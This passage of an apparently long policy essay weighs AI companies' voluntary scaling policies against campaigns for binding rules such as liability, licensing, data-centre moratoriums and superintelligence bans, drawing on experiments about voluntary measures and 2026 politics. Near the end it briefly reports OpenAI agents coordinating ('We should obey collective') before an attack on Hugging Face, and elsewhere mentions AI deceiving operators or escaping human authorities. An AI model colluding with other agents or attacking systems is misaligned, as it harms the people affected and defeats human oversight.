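A commenter looked through METR's staff list and named 14 people, including Barnes, who had been involved in AI safety for years. Barnes replied that some had come straight from university, some had only worked on safety part-time, and others had done non-technical jobs. She admitted that her original wording had been too strong, and the commenter agreed. She then listed from memory about 30 people at Anthropic with several years' experience of technical safety research. Another commenter agreed that METR had done little harm to the supply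 of technical researchers and that Anthropic had done a great deal.

This doesn't fully answer Habryka, who considers technical research one of the less valuable things for additional people to do. He would rather have more generalists, founders of organisations and good communicators. At least three of the 14 people on the list had worked for Open Philanthropy or Longview Philanthropy, including a former chief of staff and a person who had led grant investigations into AI. The field is short of people who can find and judge grants, so METR may have reduced its capacity for grantmaking more than its capacity for technical research.

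METR is also small. One reply pointed out that the UK AI Security Institute is much larger than METR or Apollo, and that Coefficient Giving probably employs more generalists than METR. Habryka agreed that Anthropic and OpenAI had absorbed more people than METR, but thought METR and Apollo came next. He also thinks many people joined the companies to work on scaling policies and are now very unlikely to leave. If he is right, they will remain unavailable for other work even after those policies end.

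Work on conditional pauses displaced more ambitious work only if the people doing it would have been willing to do the more ambitious work instead. Karnofsky doubted this in a belated reply to a critic of his 2023 case for conditional pauses. He wrote that only a handful of people had been working out the details of such pauses when the critic complained, although companies later formed teams to do it. He thought most of that handful would otherwise have worked on evaluations, or on something else short of campaigning for an immediate pause.

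Even if he is right about most of them, the exceptions could matter because so few people campaign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 people work on pledges and tests while 20 campaign for strong rules. If 5% of the 400 would otherwise have campaigned, there would have been 40 campaigners instead of 20.

### Whether grant records can settle it

Published figures suggest that evaluations took a large share of at least one funder's money. Open Philanthropy committed $25 million through its first call for AI agent benchmarks, which closed in July 2024, and spent $46 million on technical AI safety in all of 2024. But the call opened in 2023, and the grants may fall under more than one year or programme, so treating the first figure as a share of the second would be misleading. Coefficient Giving's later call on AI governance covered both pledges and laws in a single budget.

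Classifying every grant would help, but it would not show what the money displaced. Rejected applications would be the most useful records for that. If funders turned down credible campaigns for strong rules while approving evaluation grants of similar quality, the critics would have good evidence of displacement. If hardly anyone proposed such a campaign, the field lacked people or ideas. But funders rarely publish rejections, and the best campaigners may not have applied to a funder they expected to refuse them.

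If money is as plentiful as it seems, displacement is a more serious worry for someone choosing a job than for a donor deciding whether to give METR another million dollars. The exception is if METR uses the money to hire people who would otherwise campaign.

### Whether weak policies reassure people

Simeon Campos, founder of the risk-management non-profit SaferAI, made the most direct early attack on scaling policies. In October 2023 he argued that the policies lacked basic parts of ordinary risk management, understated the danger, and let companies promise more than they would deliver. He expected the policies to do more harm than good.

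Campos was largely right about the documents. Two years later, researchers graded twelve frameworks, and every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. But a vague policy causes the harm he feared only if someone mistakes it for an adequate one.

Another critic suggested that supporters presented scaling policies to people concerned about safety as strong commitments that would inspire strong laws. He worried that the policies companies published, which were much weaker, could falsely reassure policymakers. He also disliked what he saw as the policies' assumptions that people need evidence of danger before they act, that the right protections will be ready in time, and that AI development should otherwise continue roughly as planned.

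The critic preferred the approach in a paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in which developers must show that their plans keep risks acceptably low, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. Governments would also be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it. The critic had not seen a company policy nearly as clear as the paper about the risks, the limits of testing or the need for regulation.

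Karnofsky had already questioned a similar demand, that companies prove it is safe to build larger models, by asking how strong the proof would have to be. Somebody might, for example, steal a model and later discover a technique that made it catastrophically dangerous. He wrote that nobody knows how to rule this out, so requiring developers to do so before training anything larger amounts to an immediate pause. A lower standard of proof might be compatible with scaling policies. In 2026 he suggested something like the approval process for medicines, which is closer to what the critic wanted. This suggests that the two sides differed partly over timing.

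The charge that supporters say one thing and publish another fits some of them better than others. Christiano and METR wrote publicly in 2023 that voluntary policies were not enough. Karnofsky says that almost no supporter sees scaling policies as a substitute for regulation. He accepts that early descriptions should have made this clearer, and leans towards thinking that "responsible scaling policy" was a poor name.

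The charge fits some Anthropic employees better, as Drake Thomas's admissions about overstated commitments and recruitment show. The clearest evidence of false reassurance therefore concerns people who already took AI risk seriously, some of whom took jobs partly because of that reassurance.

There is less evidence that the policies satisfied legislators. California's lawmakers clearly did not conclude that the voluntary system was good enough, though they might have asked for more if the frameworks had not existed.

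### Accepting an improvement and calling it insufficient

Karnofsky agrees that a modest improvement can do net harm if people mistake it for a solution. He thinks the best response is to accept the improvement, say that it is insufficient, and trust oneself to win the argument that more is needed. Opposing a helpful measure because other people may overrate it "feels icky" to him. It makes public debate more confusing, since nobody can tell which outcomes an advocate prefers. It also makes coalitions harder to build, because people agree more easily that a proposal improves on the present situation than that it is better than whatever might have passed without it.

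His advice is hard for critics to follow. They have to keep saying that a policy is inadequate after the company has received good publicity for it, and journalists may lose interest. The company can also quote the critics' praise and leave out their reservations.

Constant criticism has drawbacks too. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter complained that companies and regulators have little reason to adopt a measure if critics immediately call it meaningless and make a new demand. He wanted people to praise scaling policies as a good start and add that there was more to do. A second reader compared the problem to climate change. Campaigners may run out of time if they wait for companies to feel ready, but companies may stop cooperating if asked for more than they think they can manage.

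Karnofsky's view also depends on his belief that progress usually makes further progress easier. If a small step makes people less interested in a larger one, accepting every small step is a bad strategy, even if everyone describes the steps honestly. Psychologists and political scientists have tested whether small steps have this effect in other areas of policy.

### Experiments on voluntary measures and public demand

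In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments to measure how voters, activists and government officials responded when companies adopted voluntary environmental programmes, the case most like AI company pledges. The research covered six environmental issues, according to *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*.

Fairly modest voluntary programmes made citizens, activists and politicians less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. Malhotra suggested in an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019) that companies may use this effect deliberately. By doing more than the law requires, they can signal to these groups that they are solving the problem themselves and that burdensome regulation is unnecessary.

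David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found something similar in six experiments on government policy, published in 2019. In the first, 201 people recruited online imagined that they were policymakers. They read about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a "nudge", a small change in how people are offered a choice. Under the nudge, electricity companies would put households on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out.

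Half the participants could only accept or reject the tax. The others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Support for the tax was 70% when it was the only option and 55% when the nudge was also available.

Later experiments varied how much participants read about the tax's cost, replaced the green nudge with one about pensions, and recruited graduates of a public policy school. The graduates gave their views on both policies in turn, so for them the table compares those who considered the tax first with those who considered the nudge first.

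| Participants and policy | Support without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, carbon tax | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| Online, carbon tax (repeat) | 72% | 63% | No |
| Online, carbon tax with its cost emphasised | 46% | 38% | No |
| Online, costly carbon tax (new participants) | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| Online, costly carbon tax with a pension nudge | 44% | 44% | No |
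| Policy graduates, carbon tax | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| Policy graduates, larger social security programme | 64% | 54% | No |

People became less keen on the carbon tax when the other policy addressed the same problem. The pension nudge had no effect on support for the tax, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. More than half of the policy graduates had held a job that influenced public policy, and among them the nudge significantly reduced support for both the carbon tax and the larger social security programme.

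Participants generally thought the nudge would work at least as well as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. Hagmann and his colleagues suspect that people exaggerate the benefits of a cheap solution because they want to avoid an expensive one. But the nudge reduced support for the tax even among participants who knew the tax was more effective.

In another online experiment, 61% of participants supported the carbon tax when they considered it first, but only 43% did when they considered it after the nudge. Support for the nudge was about 86% either way. If AI policy works similarly, campaigners can ask for strong rules first without losing support for weaker measures, but they may lose support for the strong rules if they ask for the weaker measures first.

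The last experiment tested a remedy. Support for the tax was 70% among people who considered it first and 60% among those who considered the nudge first. Support rose to 72% when the description of the nudge explained how little it would achieve, and to 73% when participants read that the government could use the tax revenue to reduce other taxes. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary, learning about the nudge's small effect did not make people less likely to support it. Ho concluded that governments can use nudges without undermining stronger policies if they set realistic expectations.

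This experiment supports Karnofsky's advice to accept an improvement and call it insufficient, but the participants who received the warning read it just before making their decisions. Neither an AI company nor a minister who would rather not legislate has much reason to present the company's pledge with such a warning.

### How far the experiments apply to AI

The study by Malhotra and colleagues is the better guide, because its voluntary programmes came from companies and some of its participants were government officials. AI companies are well short of complete participation, as the missing Seoul frameworks show, and the gaps probably make the existing pledges less reassuring. If donors persuade the remaining companies to publish frameworks, they will improve safety practice at those companies, but the study's finding about complete participation implies that they may also weaken the argument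 for a law.

The carbon tax experiments apply less well to AI. A carbon tax would raise participants' own bills. Most voters would not expect to pay directly for limits on AI developers, so they may feel less need to believe in a cheap alternative. But politicians who worry about economic growth or competition with China could feel that need strongly.

Emphasising the cost of the tax also reduced support for it by about 26 percentage points among people who could choose only the tax, while offering the nudge reduced support by about eight points in the same experiment. Opponents who persuade the public that AI rules would be expensive may therefore do more to prevent those rules than company pledges do.

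All the participants in Hagmann's experiments also made hypothetical choices in a single sitting, moments after reading about the weaker measure. Most voters have probably never read an AI company's framework. Over several years of political debate, a dramatic incident such as the break-in at Hugging Face could easily influence them more than a pledge they barely remember.

A donor also needs to estimate how much a fall in support changes the chance of a law passing, which is difficult. When support for the tax fell from 70% to 55%, a majority still favoured it. A drop of the same size could defeat a bill that was expected to pass by only a few votes, but would not affect a bill with no prospect of passing.

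Corporate action can also increase support for legislation. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, contrast this idea with the idea that corporate action reduces public support. Their examples include cage-free eggs, the subject of the campaign that Karnofsky offers as a model. A company that changes its practices shows that the change is affordable, and it may then want a law that imposes the same cost on its competitors.

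Recent AI policy offers some evidence that voluntary commitments can lead to legislation and some that they can forestall it. California's lawmakers treated company frameworks as a reason to legislate. The White House accord of September 2026 looks more like a case of forestalling, since the companies and the president announced voluntary promises while Congress had passed no comparable law. But President Trump had already tried to limit state regulation of AI, so he might have opposed a binding law even without the accord.

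Voluntary measures can also postpone a law without preventing it. In a formal model, *Private Politics and Public Regulation* finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. That trade-off may be good for many industries, but it is much worse if AI becomes dangerous within a few years, because a law delayed by three years may come too late to control the models it was meant for.

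The experiments give reason to expect some pre-emption, but they can't show how much. A donor who funds pledges should at least pay for public explanations of what the pledges leave undone. In the experiments, that kind of information removed the harm at almost no cost.

### When funders assume that strong rules are impossible

A donor who decides that strong rules cannot pass may help make that true. Without money, campaigners cannot hire staff, and legislators hear little demand for strong rules. The next donor sees little political interest and reaches the same conclusion.

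Each of these decisions can be sensible on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign would raise the chance of strong rules by 15 percentage points if it had $50 million, but would have no effect with less. Five donors have $10 million each. A donor who expects the others to stay out will correctly conclude that contributing would achieve nothing. If all five reason this way, the campaign never starts, and none of them learns that it could have worked. Small trial grants would not reveal the mistake either, because the effect appears only at full scale.

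Coefficient Giving cannot use this excuse, because it has enough money to fund all of such a campaign. It therefore has to treat political support partly as something it can change. Its public judgement of what is realistic may also influence smaller donors and people choosing careers.

Habryka gives some evidence that people in AI policy did not try hard enough. He says that in 2024 and 2025 they mostly failed to make the case for existential risk directly to policymakers because they were focused on evaluations, conditional promises and company policies. In his experience, almost every policymaker who seriously considers that case concludes that preventing artificial superintelligence is paramount. However, policymakers who agree to spend hours on the subject are probably more open to the argument than their colleagues.

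Others have complained about the main funder more directly. One forum commenter said that people in the Open Philanthropy network had kept prioritizing work with AI companies and national security interests. Another had heard a few people say that Open Philanthropy made it harder to campaign publicly for AI safety policies because it feared the effect on Anthropic. This second complaint is hearsay, and the commenter gave no specific example. Campaigners have also had other funders. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has supported groups that work with the public to restrict unsafe AI, through grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

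Coefficient Giving is open to funding work on binding rules, which its call for proposals on AI governance also covered. Karnofsky, who used to help lead the organisation, says he has long favoured raising general awareness of AI risk, and Habryka thanked him for supporting it. But raising awareness is different from campaigning for a particular law, and the published totals do not show how much Coefficient Giving spent on either.

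Karnofsky mainly answers the critics by arguing that events have proved them wrong about politics. Political will to slow AI has fallen well short of what he hoped. He accepts that this undermines some of the original case for scaling policies, but thinks it counts even more heavily against movements that demanded an immediate pause. The critics can reply that those movements never had comparable funding. Neither the funded strategy nor the largely unfunded one produced a pause, so their results cannot show what the pause movements would have achieved with the same money.

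Karnofsky also had a reason besides feasibility. He thinks a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point where Anthropic's original policy implied the company should stop, because researchers would have lost opportunities to study more advanced models and the world would have gained almost no protection from catastrophe. A funder who believes this would have declined to fund a pause in 2023 even if it had been politically possible.

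Habryka's position is closer to this than it first appears. He never thought governments could agree on a sudden pause in 2023, and he does not think a short one would have been useful in itself. Given the choice, he would probably have halted progress at the level of capability he now expects in early 2027. He would have supported an earlier pause mainly because it would have made later ones much more likely.

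Both men therefore think that early steps prepare the way for later ones. Karnofsky wanted to begin with promises that companies would accept, and Habryka with rules that slow development a little from the start. If governments will one day have to stop dangerous development at short notice, the practice they get from limiting AI development is closer to what they will need than the practice companies get from writing frameworks. But governments can get that practice only if somebody first persuades them to pass a rule that limits development.

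## What critics would fund instead

Habryka judges a policy by how much it slows the growth of AI capabilities now and how much easier it makes slowing that growth later. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he listed measures that might do this, including liability for harm, moratoriums on building data centres, taxes on AI chips, and partial nationalisation, none of which depends on a model first failing a test.

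The Center for AI Safety reached a similar view in 2024. It thought company frameworks were useful as one layer of protection but did not deserve most of the movement's political effort, and that campaigning for them had brought diminishing returns since the White House commitments of 2023. It preferred binding law, including rules for the companies that make and rent out AI chips.

Donors can fund only the work that might lead to these laws, such as research, drafting, meetings with legislators and public campaigns. American tax law also limits how much charities may spend on lobbying, so some of the money has to go through other kinds of organisation.

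### Telling legislators about extinction risk

Habryka's first choice is to tell legislators plainly that AI could kill everyone. He thinks those who take this seriously will want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. If he is right, advocates do not have to agree on a single bill in advance.

The best test of this idea so far is the work of ControlAI, a British non-profit. In December 2024 its staff began contacting parliamentarians they had never met. By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, so roughly one MP in 14 had signed. The other 32 sat in the devolved legislatures.

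Most of the cost of such a campaign is staff time. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI says that each new supporter took less effort than the last, because existing supporters made introductions and MPs were more willing to join colleagues they trusted. If so, early donations achieve more than the first few signatures suggest, though ControlAI has an interest in donors believing this. By March, it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 American congressional offices, and it says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament (ControlAI, 2026).

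However, signing is easy for MPs and doesn't oblige them to do anything else. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, the text they signed, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security but calls only for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which the British government had already promised.

More than 70 MPs and peers went further in September 2026, asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. ControlAI had drafted a bill for the ban, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced as a private member's bill, a kind that rarely becomes law. Its second reading was due on 13 November, but it was unlikely to get much further without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The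 Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The government also rejected a Liberal Democrat peer's proposal, backed by ControlAI, for a "kill switch", an emergency power to shut down a runaway AI system.

The campaign has therefore changed what a sizeable minority of legislators will say in public, but it has not changed government policy. In the earlier worked example, the value of advocacy, *e*, depends only on how much it raises the chance of strong rules, and nobody has shown how much 125 signatures raise that chance. But ministers rarely adopt a policy that no backbencher has asked for, so a campaign that will succeed may look much like this one after two years.

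### Liability for harm

Liability makes developers pay for the damage their models do, which gives them a reason to prevent it even if no regulator knows which precautions to require. Habryka also sees liability as an immediate tax on AI development that falls more heavily on future, more capable systems.

California came close to enacting a law of this kind with SB 1047. The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Developers would also have had to undergo annual audits and keep the ability to shut their models down.

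If a violation led to deaths, injuries or damage, the state's Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $1 billion, a first penalty could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

The legislature passed the bill in 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anybody used them in risky settings. He also thought it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models became just as dangerous. Critics say almost the same thing about voluntary pledges, which suggests that politicians can use the complaint against any measure that covers only part of the problem. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the written safety plans and dropped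 the general duty of care. New York's RAISE Act has no such duty either.

Liability works worst for the largest disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth, and no court would be left to hear a claim after an accident that killed everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $1 trillion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 billion. It would refuse to spend $2 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, although the public would gain five times that amount.

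Supporters can answer that smaller accidents will probably come first, and that paying for those will push companies to fix the same weaknesses. A law could also require insurance, which would give an insurer a reason to inspect the company. Neither answer helps much against a model that behaves well until it is able to do something catastrophic. But a donor could fund the legal research and drafting fairly cheaply, and SB 1047 shows that a legislature will pass such a bill.

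### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer has to show that a powerful model is safe and get official permission before training or releasing it. The government does not have to wait for proof of danger. Karnofsky's suggestion of something like the approval process for medicines would be one version.

Habryka counts licensing among the direct measures but guesses, without giving his reasons, that it would backfire. One plausible worry is that the public would take a licence to mean that the state has checked a model, when the science of checking is still immature. Another is that the largest companies could best afford the lawyers, and would have years to win over their regulators. Supporters of licensing could reply that a regulator can refuse a licence when the evidence is poor. That depends on officials being willing to block a profitable product because nobody understands it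 well enough.

A donor who wants licensing would pay for evaluation research, detailed standards, and training for people who might staff the regulator. A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would help prepare for licensing. According to LegisLetter's summary, *S. 2938*, the bill would create a Department of Energy programme to evaluate systems trained with more than 10^26 operations for dangers that include deceiving their operators or hiding what they can do. The department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for a permanent framework.

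By contrast, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

### Limits on computing power and data centres

Developers train the most capable models on very large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The chips sit in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. A government can count chips and measure electricity without judging whether a model is dangerous, which makes computing power attractive to regulate.

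The Center for AI Safety wanted legal duties for chip designers, manufacturers and cloud companies, and suggested research into enforcement mechanisms built into the chips. Habryka mentions taxes on chips and tariffs on importing them. A donor could fund research into the built-in mechanisms as well as campaigns for these policies.

A fixed cap on the computing power used for training weakens as developers become more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, an invented figure, then after two years a cap of 10^25 operations would allow a model as able as one that had once required 9 × 10^25. To keep the same limit on ability, the government would have to keep lowering the cap until it covered hardware that many ordinary businesses own. The cap would still have delayed development somewhat, which is all some of its supporters want.

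The boldest American proposal concerns the buildings. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in March 2026 to stop anyone building or upgrading AI data centres. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The moratorium would last until Congress expressly ended it and passed laws that met these conditions:

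- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and do not threaten "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the wealth from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them.
- New data centres do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they create union jobs.
- Local communities can reject them.

The bill quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, so concern about extinction is part of its stated purpose. But only the first condition deals with the safety of AI models. The bill would also ban exports of chips for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws, which partly answers the objection that developers would build abroad. The bill remains in committee.

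States and towns have gone further than Congress. In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul stopped New York from issuing environmental permits for data centres above 50 megawatts for a year, the first statewide pause in the country, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). The legislatures of Maine and Vermont had also passed moratoriums, but ION Analytics reported that both governors vetoed them and attempts to override the vetoes failed. By August more than 100 local governments had banned or restricted data centres, blocking or delaying an estimated $64 billion of projects, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on 3 November and favoured limits in 40.

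Habryka believes these campaigns come mostly from a general feeling that AI is frightening and bad, and only partly from what he considers confused ideas about environmental harm. The local evidence points more towards concerns about electricity. Hochul cited utility bills and natural resources. An organiser in Florida told Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that people on their doorsteps almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, a political researcher told FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) that worries about home electricity bills and the power grid were equally strong in cities, suburbs and farming areas. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centres a "convenient proxy" for larger debates about the future, which leaves some room for Habryka's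 explanation.

The opponents' motive determines what would satisfy them. Projects will probably fare better if companies build their own power plants and pay for their own grid connections, according to the National Law Review. New York will lift its pause once it has written standards for new sites, according to CBS News' *New York enacts nation's first statewide moratorium on data centers*. Neither the private power supply nor the site standards would make an AI model safer.

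Local limits also push construction elsewhere. The head of Maine's chamber of commerce warned that a moratorium would make the state "an outlier", Bloomberg Government reported in *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Owners of existing data centres may profit, since scarcity raises their rents, and a developer short of capacity can move chips from serving customers to training its next model. Still, if enough places refuse new data centres, companies will build more slowly, whatever the voters' reasons. A donor who cares about catastrophe could join this coalition but would have little control over what it settles for.

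### Banning superintelligence

Some campaigners would ban the most dangerous kind of AI and leave the rest alone. Miotti, the head of ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely pacing AI development, as Amodei and other chief executives proposed in September, would do nothing to remove the threat of extinction.

On 3 September Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Later that month, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had staff and safety rules, and would ban superintelligence permanently. According to The Standard, during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system that took at least 10^25 operations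 to train, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Read literally, this rule might stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a jailbreak. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. Both bills are in committee.

A weak point of Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is its definition of superintelligence. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so, as well as any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

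Sobel's British bill avoids some of this difficulty because it defines superintelligence by the damage it could do. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill covers AI that could seriously harm national security because it can neutralise or get round the human authorities in charge. It would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources a developer would need to build such a system. This definition better describes what campaigners fear, but officials would still have to recognise the ability before a system used it.

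A national ban does not bind other countries, so both bills call for international agreements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft agreement in 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used to train AI and forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

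The two countries do not trust each other, so much of the draft deals with verification. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners used them for. Research would be harder to police, because a few people can work out a better training method on a whiteboard. For this, the draft relies on legal prohibitions and several kinds of monitoring. MIRI thinks the plan would work technically if governments adopted it soon, but admits that more efficient methods could undermine it and that the political will does not yet exist.

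Sceptics say that no great power would give up a decisive military advantage. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, replies that governments would also endanger themselves if they lost control of AI inside their own military systems. The heads of leading companies have offered some conditional support. The moratorium bill's findings cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined, and Amodei, who said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. These statements carry little risk for them while a joint pause seems remote, but governments could quote them if negotiations began.

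A donor would mostly pay for verification technology, treaty drafting, and unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts. These take years to prepare, which is a reason to start before governments want them.

### Which approach has made more progress

Karnofsky compared the two approaches on narrow goals and on broad ones, and thought that frameworks and testing were ahead on both.

His narrow comparison between frameworks and explicit attempts to slow AI still holds, because several laws now require frameworks while the American and British bans remain proposals. New York's order does not count as an explicit slowdown, because he excludes rules that mainly serve another purpose and happen to obstruct AI. The comparison slightly favours frameworks, since companies had already accepted them and their supporters began three years before the bills of September 2026.

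The broad comparison has become much closer. Karnofsky put Habryka's examples of direct regulation, including data-centre moratoriums, in this category. He made his case early in 2026, before New York paused permits and voters approved 40 local limits. Direct regulation is now arguably ahead in the number of official decisions, but that count is misleading because many of the limits apply only to sites above 25 megawatts, or for as little as 180 days.

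Neither side has achieved much by Habryka's own standard. METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, so no law had visibly slowed the company at the frontier. Construction limits could take longer to have an effect, because a data centre that a town rejects today might not have opened for another year or two.

Habryka also thinks support for slowing AI is growing. He said political interest in slowing it was about what he had expected in 2023, or slightly higher, and that he would have been surprised if many useful laws had already passed. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites polls in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Sixty-seven per cent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

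Polls like these show that support is high, but they don't show that it has risen. The timing of the bills and the behaviour of candidates are better evidence of a change. Texas elected a governor who wants an immediate moratorium on data centres. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House ban, has called on Democrats to prioritise a pause and a ban from their first day in charge.

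The midterm elections helped them. Wiblin reports that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and he guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash. Mother Jones cites a poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote, but the poll combined the two, so we can't separate fear of AI from anger about electricity bills.

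The president is the main obstacle. Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and in September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and 40 in the House. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably overcome a filibuster, but that overriding a veto would be very hard unless Congress weakened the rules until they were not especially useful.

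He expects the easiest measures to be whistleblower protection, incident reporting, stricter export controls, and proper funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Congress could attach to a bill the president cannot easily veto. Most of these resemble the transparency laws that Karnofsky considers more achievable.

Wiblin suggests that Congress could require companies to secure their model weights against theft by China before training more powerful models, which he presents as common sense with support in both parties. But Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not reach this level of security in time without pausing. Such a law might therefore become the strictest if-then commitment anyone has passed, with support from legislators who would never vote for a pause.

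Diplomacy has progressed less than domestic politics. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the two governments agreed to hold talks about advanced AI and set up a channel for incidents, Reuters reported. The channel could build some of the trust that an agreement like MIRI's would need, but neither government accepted any limit on development.

### Funding both

Direct measures need evaluations to very different degrees:

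| Measure | What officials must establish | Need for evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Who caused the harm, and whether they took reasonable care | Mainly investigations after incidents |
| Licensing | Whether a model is safe enough to train or release | Essential |
| Cap on training | How much computing power a developer used | None for enforcement, but useful for setting the cap |
| Data-centre moratorium | Whether anybody is building | None, unless safety is a condition for ending it |
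| Ban based on ability | Whether a system has the forbidden ability, or could easily gain it | Essential |
| International halt | Where the chips are and what they are doing | Little at first, but essential for deciding when to resume |

Caps and moratoriums can start without a capability test to trigger them, which is an advantage while the tests are unreliable. But a government will need good tests to decide whether to lift the restrictions. A donor who funds only the campaign for a halt may therefore help create a rule that nobody knows how to end, and some legislators will refuse to vote for it for that reason.

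Evaluations have also helped campaigners directly. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged before the attack on Hugging Face, including "We should obey collective". Outside investigators had helped uncover the agents' conduct. The announcement also quotes promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to stop development under certain conditions, accuses the companies of doing nothing meaningful to keep those promises, and says the bill would hold the companies to them. Here the pledges gave supporters of a much stronger law an argument they would not otherwise have had.

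Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI could kill everyone, did the most to build support in Congress. He guesses that it will take another event at least as shocking to change Trump's mind or override him. He wants people to draft good legislation now because politicians will have little time to think in the days after such an event, and the public may want to punish AI companies in ways that don't improve safety.

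As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance of such an event during this Congress, and that preparation raises the chance of strong rules afterwards from 10% to 30%. The gain is 20% of 20 percentage points, or four points. That is more than the 1.9 points advocacy needed to beat weak pledges in the earlier example, but less than the 9.5 it needed to beat good ones. If the event were twice as likely, the gain would be eight points, close to 9.5 but still below it.

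A large funder could pay for drafting, advocacy and evaluations, but one organisation should probably not do all three. An evaluator that campaigned for a ban might lose its access to the companies, and legislators might discount its findings. A campaign group that relied on the companies for information would also find it hard to criticise them. A donor who supports both METR and ControlAI, which openly calls for a ban, has some protection against being wrong about either.
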